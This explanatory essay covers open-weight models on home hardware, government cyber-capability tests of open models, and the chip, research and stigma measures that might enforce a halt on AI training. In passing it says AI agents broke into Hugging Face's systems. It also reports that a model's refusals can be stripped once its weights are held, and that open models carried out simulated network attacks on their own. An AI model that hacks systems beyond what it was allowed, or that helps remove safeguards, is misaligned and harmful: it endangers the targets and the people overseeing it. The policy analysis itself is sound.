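People who have more memory or accept slower output can run much bigger models. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that the company Axel Labs ran a model with 748 billion parameters on one RTX 4090. The computer also needed a very large main memory, because a model that size takes up about 400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. According to Ferreira's *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (2026), the program Colibrì ran a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 gigabytes of main memory, but slowly.

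An expensive laptop is a more practical option. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists the best open-weight model that the top MacBook Pro of the time, with 128 gigabytes of memory, could run at five or more tokens per second. On one index of capability, these models' scores rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. But the scores are for the full-precision models, and the laptop could run the May 2026 model only with most of its parameters cut to about 2 bits each. That version may well be worse.

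### What government tests of open-weight models found

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the model's parameters. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore test what the leading open-weight models could help an attacker do.

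AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months between open-weight models and the frontier.

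These results may make the open models look closer to the frontier than they are. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will make similar jumps. In July, the two agencies tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was better than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test of building attacks on a web browser's software, the leading models ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

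Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it the goal and a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and nothing happened when the model took actions that would normally set off an alarm.

A model can lag the frontier and still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capability. But it found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. The model did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai was worried enough to withhold the model's parameters for two weeks while outside partners tested it.

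Safeguards on these models offer little protection. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a software attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. CAISI didn't grade those answers for accuracy, so the test doesn't show that they would help anyone make a weapon. Both agencies point out that anyone with a model's parameters can remove its refusals altogether.

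CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-center chips, so its results can't show how dangerous a model on a gaming card would be. An attacker also doesn't need to own data-center chips while they are easy to rent. AISI estimates that, at the developers' prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model.

A training halt could change that. If governments monitored the data centers, they could forbid operators to run models without safeguards, and much of the misuse would have to move to private machines, which would be slow for long attacks. Even at 120 tokens per second, a gaming card would need almost ten days to write 100 million tokens, and at five tokens per second it would need more than seven months. The real times would be shorter, because the model reads many of the tokens in such an attack, and reading is much faster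 than writing.

### More people at the same level, or leaders at a higher one

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of more efficient AI in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Suppose a better training method reaches a given capability with a third of the computation. More people can then reach that capability, which is the access effect. The companies with the most computing power can use the same method to train more capable models than before, which is the performance effect.

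In normal times, the two effects happen together. If a leading company has a million times as much computing power as a hobbyist, a threefold gain in efficiency helps both, and the company keeps its millionfold advantage. New dangers therefore tend to appear first in a few large companies and reach everybody else later. AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar.

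Both effects would continue under a construction moratorium. A training halt would end the performance effect for the leaders, because they couldn't legally use a better method in a large training run. But the access effect would continue as long as home hardware improved or anyone found and shared better methods.

Over the first few years of a halt, proliferation risk could rise while frontier risk hardly changed. But with no stronger models on the way, defenders would know the worst that any model could do and have years to prepare for it. They could also run the same models on far more hardware than attackers had, because MIRI's version of a halt lets data centers keep running existing models.

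### What a freeze does to the lag

Epoch AI gives three reasons why home models have kept up so well. Developers of open-weight models have increased their training compute about as fast as developers of closed models, they have used stronger models to train small ones, and better graphics cards can run larger models. A freeze could affect each of these differently, and the effects would depend on its rules.

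| Rule | Best models in data centers | New open-weight models | Lag of home models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction moratorium | keep improving, more slowly | keep coming | about the same, perhaps shorter |
| MIRI's training halt | stop improving | only fairly small ones, with approval | shrinks |
| Plan A after 2030 | improve under a shared limit, with a pause in the mid-2030s | none from big companies | grows, except during the pause |

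If the United States alone stopped building data centers, the lag might shrink a little. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so their developers could keep growing while the American frontier slowed.

Under MIRI's agreement, the large open-weight models would stop coming, but the small ones that people run at home might not. A developer with approval could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model that uses 3 billion parameters on each token, as Qwen4-35B-A3B does, that would pay for

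10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10⁹) ≈ 56 trillion tokens,

which is a very large amount of text for such a small model. An ordinary model with 27 billion parameters would get only about 6 trillion. Whether regulators would approve such runs, and let the developer give the results away, is another matter.

Developers could also keep improving small models during a freeze by distilling existing frontier models. In distillation, a strong model writes out solutions to many problems, and a developer trains a weaker model to imitate them. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. Four months later, a version that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1 model scored 62%.

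This is cheap enough to do at home. A million solutions of 5,000 tokens each would take

6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁹ ≈ 10²¹ FLOP,

or less than five months' work for one RTX 5090. A model of this size is far too big for the card to train in full, but hobbyists get around that by leaving a compressed copy of the model unchanged and training a small set of extra parameters alongside it.

However, a student model learns only from what appears in the teacher's answers. Companies make their closed models refuse requests for attack software, so distillation should transfer the skill of writing it less well than mathematics or ordinary programming. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind the American models at building attacks. During a halt, companies would still run their best closed models, and people could keep collecting those models' answers unless the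 companies detected and stopped it.

Reinforcement learning over a network is another way to improve a downloaded model, but it may not work as well as INTELLECT-2's organizers hoped. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They say it's unclear whether the scattered hardware caused this, since the tests found problems with this kind of training in general.

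Home users could also get more out of a model without changing it, by letting it think for longer or try again. If Kimi K3 really completes the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

about as high as the chance that the best closed model in that test would succeed in a single attempt. One success in ten is a very rough estimate of the true rate, of course. In a real network the failed attempts might also alert the defenders. Repetition works best where failure costs nothing and success is easy to recognize, as in solving a puzzle or looking for flaws in software on one's own computer.

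Home users would probably gain most from better hardware. They would still have the big open-weight models available when the halt began, and by Epoch AI's measure those would be only about four months behind the frontier. But most people don't have enough memory to run them at home. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a graphics card with 64 gigabytes of memory could hold about 100 billion parameters, and a halt might bring such cards sooner by freeing up memory chips.

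If home models were a year behind when a halt began and kept improving at their usual rate, they would match the frozen frontier about a year later. They would probably take longer, because much of their past improvement came from new models that data centers would no longer be training. They might never catch up in factual knowledge, because a small model doesn't have room to store as much. Once a home model had learned what it could from the strongest existing model, further progress would have to come from original research or new training runs, both of which would be difficult on home hardware.

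The timing of the halt would also matter a great deal. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that open-weight models would match Mythos and Fable, a model of the same class, in 6 to 12 months if trends held. Home users could download a model at that level if the halt began after open-weight models caught up, but before then they would have to approach it by distilling a closed and guarded model.

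### Plan A's end to new open-weight models

Plan A would deal with this by having the United States and China stop big companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search private computers for old ones, so the models people had already downloaded would stay in use. But unlike in a training halt, the companies would keep improving their closed models for most of the decade. By 2035, the newest open-weight model from a big company would be about five years old. People could still distill the newer closed models, which would narrow the gap, but home machines would probably fall further behind than they are today.

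One objection to keeping the best models only on a few companies' servers is that it concentrates power, because those companies and their governments decide who may use the models and for what. People who can download a model can use it without permission from a company or government, and nobody can change their copy or take it away. CFG, a European think tank, says open-weight models prevent power from concentrating but require strong defenses against misuse.

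Plan A would require companies to publish their research, which would let any company with enough computing power build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. This would make it harder for one company or one government to control AI, but it would do much less for individuals, who would still lack the hardware.

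Alexander supports the plan but is less confident than its authors that this would work. He worries that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models without imposing the duty to publish. He also doubts that the ban would restrict freedom much in practice. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and if that rises to $10 billion by 2030, companies may stop giving them away even without a ban. People who rely on these models already depend on the generosity of a few Chinese companies.

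Supporters of open models also value them for defense. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, the company used GLM-5.2 to help fight them off. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that whatever stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. This objection would be somewhat weaker during a training halt, since the hospital would have years to prepare for models that were no longer improving. Under Plan A, closed models would keep improving, but defenders without access to them would have only the same old open models as the attackers.

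## Whether controls could be tightened before home machines suffice

A training halt that works today could become too weak as home machines and algorithms improve, unless governments tightened it. Scholl and Habryka disagree about whether governments could do that without intruding heavily on ordinary people. Scholl expects superintelligence eventually unless controls go far beyond those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Habryka replied that "eventually" might mean a hundred years or more, and that a society doesn't have to let it happen at all. A society that can freeze data centers, Habryka argued, can also stop research into more efficient algorithms and stop making faster chips. It could use the time to develop chips that respect their owners' privacy but can't run dangerous programs.

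A hundred years is about right if gaming cards improve and algorithms don't. Grok 4 took about 190,000 RTX 5090 card-years. If the top gaming card kept getting 11% faster each year, one card could do that training in a year after

log 190,000 ÷ log 1.11 ≈ 116 years.

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate, though. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year. If home hardware improved at that rate for the same money, the wait would be 34 years. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, the wait would be less than ten years.

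One participant in the debate expected that in 10 to 15 years people could train models better than today's best on machines too small to count as a data center. Habryka agreed that this could happen if algorithms kept improving at their current speed. But he thought governments could prevent it fairly easily by slowing research on algorithms and controlling purchases of more than about a million dollars' worth of advanced hardware. Someone else asked why those restrictions should be easier to get than a data-center ban. Habryka answered that he was arguing about how invasive the rules would have to be, not about whether politicians would pass them.

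### Restricting research

MIRI's agreement would ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would have governments check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. In *The Closing Window*, also written for MIRI, Barnett (2026) thinks governments would need some restrictions like these to hold AI back for more than a few months. He warns that controls on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

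Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them in secret. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and states might keep inspectors out of their classified research programs. If AI systems could do the research, tracking human researchers would accomplish much less.

Habryka imagines that the authorities would leave most of computer science alone but visit anyone who tried to publish a way to double training efficiency. He compares this to nuclear weapons, and credits the IAEA with heavily curtailing research into cheaper ones. The agency has no general power over research, so national secrecy laws are probably the main reason for any such restraint.

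Another participant objected that governments seldom stop basic research, even when it is potentially dangerous, citing laser enrichment of uranium. Enrichment is the hardest step in making a uranium bomb, and it currently takes specialized equipment that is hard to hide. Physicists have explored laser methods since the 1970s, and a cheap one might someday work in a basement. The participant believed that the authorities would question anyone who openly developed a system to enrich kilograms of uranium, but that people everywhere can legally invent the lasers it would require and publish their work. The participant's doctoral adviser had written a book chapter on laser enrichment that suggested future research and didn't mention the danger.

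The example shows that governments tolerate such research, but it doesn't show that tolerating it ends badly, because nobody has found a cheap method yet. If someone did, governments could still guard the uranium. They would have no such fallback with an efficient training algorithm, because anyone using it would need only a gaming card.

Habryka accepted this description of how nuclear research works. He thinks similar rules for AI would deter most large investors, and he is about 85% confident that this would be enough, because he doesn't expect independent researchers to get there soon. His opponent thought the rules might barely slow the basic discoveries but would suppress the products and demonstrations that warn the public how far the research has come.

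This depends again on whether important discoveries require large experiments. If they do, scaring off investors would stop most of them. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of algorithm could come from small experiments, the police would have to find people running unusual programs on ordinary gaming computers.

Plan A relies more on incentives. It would require companies to publish their discoveries, which would give them less reason to pay for research. A critic pointed out that researchers have published most of AI's big advances anyway, including Google's Transformer. The requirement might therefore discourage less research than intended.

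### Stopping faster chips, or limiting what they run

Governments could police chip factories much more easily than they could police researchers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories making advanced chips as of 2023. But the same factories make chips for phones and ordinary computers, so a ban on faster chips would affect everyone who uses those devices. The ban also wouldn't limit the number of chips, so manufacturers could keep making tens of millions of graphics cards a year.

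In the discussion of Plan A, one participant suggested destroying the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them. Another thought this might be as good as Plan A, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would then be more dangerous, because it could slowly pull ahead of everyone else.

Habryka also proposed that AI chips costing more than about $1,000 should run only approved code. An authority would digitally sign each program it approved, and the chip would check the signature before running it. iPhones and game consoles already work this way. Habryka includes Android phones, although Android has long accepted apps that developers sign themselves. He doesn't think the rule would change anyone's life much.

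One participant replied that no law requires phones and consoles to be locked, and that people who dislike the restriction can buy an ordinary computer. They conceded that little would change in practice if unrestricted general-purpose processors stayed on sale. A more worried reader of Alexander's post didn't expect to lose a phone or laptop but feared restrictions on a powerful home workstation, and strongly objected to any chip that controls what its owner can do.

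Chips that are good at AI are also good at many other things, because training consists mostly of matrix arithmetic, which is useful in a lot of other software. One participant expected that in 15 years almost any serious cluster, even one built to render films, could train models better than today's. Habryka thought requiring approved code would be fairly annoying for the owners of such clusters but wouldn't cost the economy much.

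Besides approving programs, the authority would have to monitor the calculations run on graphics cards or restrict the browser features that let websites run their own. Otherwise, an approved browser could run code that nobody had approved. The authority would also have to revise the price limit often. If the price of a given level of performance fell 30% a year, a card that matched today's $2,000 card would cost $980 after two years.

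Some of the technology exists. Nvidia's H100 can check that its own basic software has a valid signature and prove this to an outsider. But Ansari finds that more ambitious features, such as meters that count FLOP and off-switches built into the chip, still need research and development. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use after another 4 years. The total is five and a half to eight years.

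### Plan A's permits and redesigned chips

Plan A's tradable permits would apply only if production of consumer hardware seemed on track to double. Governments would issue a limited number, and manufacturers could buy and sell them. People could still buy a computer without a license, but the permits would raise its price much as a tax would. Manufacturers could avoid the limit by redesigning their chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander expects the permits to last only until the redesigned chips are ready.

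Permits wouldn't achieve much while algorithms were improving quickly. If the computation needed for a given model falls threefold a year, it halves in

log 2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.63 years.

Less than eight months of research would therefore help a home network as much as doubling its hardware, which the permits were meant to prevent. The permits would be more useful if Plan A had already slowed the research.

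Nobody yet sells a fast gaming chip that can't train AI. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, describe how regulations could lead to gaming chips with inherently limited AI performance, but their paper is a design study focused on running language models. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated features that could slow AI work with little effect on other uses, but nobody has built them.

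Another possibility is a chip that can run finished models but is very bad at training them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such chips are one to four years away. Some companies already sell chips specialized for running models, but people could probably adapt some of those for training without much effort.

Nvidia has limited its gaming cards before. Nvidia's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that several new cards would mine Ethereum at reduced speed to make them less attractive to miners. A mining-software company fully defeated the limiter about a year after its launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. That limiter only had to detect one kind of calculation. Training would be harder to single out, and removing the Tensor Cores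 altogether would hurt gamers because many games use them to sharpen images.

IAPS reports that Nvidia has also limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, and that chipmakers gain commercially from such limits because they push businesses toward more expensive data-center products. But IAPS knows of no technical definition of a gaming chip precise enough that designers couldn't get around it. Limiting memory might not work either, because Chinese workshops are reportedly already upgrading the memory on gaming cards.

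Even an imperfect limit would help somewhat. If it made training ten times slower, organizers would need ten times as many new cards to compensate, and a bigger network is harder to hide. But with algorithms improving threefold a year, researchers would make up for the slowdown in about two years.

### Blocking dangerous uses without watching everyone

David Schneider-Joseph, who played a leading role in advising the U.S. government on export controls for AI chips, spent many months looking for a way to block only the excessively risky uses of those chips while preserving everyone else's privacy. He concluded that there probably isn't such a way, and he knows of no meaningful precedent for one in the history of computing.

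Schneider-Joseph also rejects the comparison with uranium. In large quantities, uranium is mainly useful for making bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor power plants without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have far more uses, and controlling them strictly would mean intruding on the people and businesses that use them. He fears that whoever ran the controls could use them to stay in power permanently, and thinks this danger is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent. He still supports some export controls and requirements that sellers check who their customers are.

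Alexander thinks people exaggerate such dangers. He compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules for the sedative Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections but most people notice nothing. This is a good answer for chip factories and data centers, but a weaker one for approved-code chips in home computers, which would give the government some control over what millions of people could run.

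A chip that couldn't train any large model would mostly avoid Schneider-Joseph's privacy objection, since nobody would have to monitor how people used it. But it would also block harmless training, such as a student's experiments or a company's work on medical images. A more selective chip would have to tell harmless training apart from the rest, and Schneider-Joseph couldn't find a way to do that.

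### Whether stigma could do some of the work

Very few people try to improve nuclear weapons as a hobby. One participant expected that many more would work on AI algorithms independently if institutions had to stop, and that the authorities would therefore have to restrict speech more than they do for nuclear weapons. Habryka agreed that more people want to improve AI, but thought this was largely because nuclear weapons carry a social stigma.

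He argues that a society willing to adopt IAEA-like controls would probably also have developed a strong stigma against advancing AI. He thinks investment would stay low mainly because of the stigma, though the rules would help. He doesn't expect this to happen by default, and he warns that the stigma could break down at any point. The remaining time would then be shorter than it is today, because other fields of science would have made relevant progress by then.

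There is little sign of such a stigma so far. In November 2026, voters passed nearly all the local restrictions on data centers, but people can object to a data center nearby and still use AI every day. Nuclear weapons became stigmatized after they destroyed two cities, and North Korea built them anyway.

Stigma would also work better against projects that need many people. A company that needs investors and hundreds of skilled employees would struggle if most people found its work shameful. Stigma would be least reliable if algorithms became efficient enough for a single gaming card to suffice, because one person could then do the work without anyone's approval.

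### Gradual progress and sudden breakthroughs

If chips that run only approved code take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, governments would have to start that long before home machines became good enough. The table uses the time until one RTX 5090, with no improvement to the card, could match Grok 4's training in a year.

| Yearly fall in computation | Time until one card is enough | Time left to start on new chips |
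|---|---|---|
| 60-fold (the highest estimate Barnett cites) | 3 years | none |
| Threefold | 11 years | 3 to 5½ years |
| Half the threefold pace | 22 years | 14 to 16½ years |
| A quarter of the threefold pace | 44 years | 36 to 38½ years |

Even these deadlines are too generous, because new chips wouldn't replace the old ones right away. If one 5090 were enough, any of the roughly 570,000 that gamers already own would do, however well Nvidia locked later models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers it impractical to recall uncontrolled consumer cards and concludes that restricting them probably isn't worth the cost. But that conclusion depends on small amounts of computing power not being very dangerous, and a big enough improvement in algorithms would change that.

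Chip controls would therefore have to be combined with restrictions on research. Locking new cards would keep the unrestricted supply from growing, and most of the old cards would break over a few decades. That would help if training still took thousands of cards, but it would come too late if algorithms improved until one old card was enough.

When progress is gradual, governments can see how much computation a given capability requires and tighten the rules as that amount falls, for example by lowering MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. In the Plan A discussion, one participant estimated that heavily restricting the supply of computing power could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years, even if research into algorithms remained legal. That would be enough time to develop chips that run only approved code and deploy them widely.

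A breakthrough might leave almost no time to tighten controls. Even at Byrnes's upper estimate of 30 person-years, a team of 30 could get from a barely working algorithm to superintelligence in a year. Governments couldn't replace the world's graphics cards that quickly, so they would have to keep the discovery from spreading or confiscate hardware. Habryka accepts that a sudden jump in efficiency is possible and calls it "the big 'if'". He thinks guarding against one might be worth giving up substantial civil liberties. But he considers it more likely that no such jump will occur, and he would first take the basic measures that would be enough in that case.

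Barnett would act early because governments may not recognize the point of no return when they reach it. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn a published method, whereas a government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise argues that technical research on chip controls must start before regulators need them, because new hardware takes a long time to develop. Governments could pay for that research now and decide later whether to require chips with these controls.
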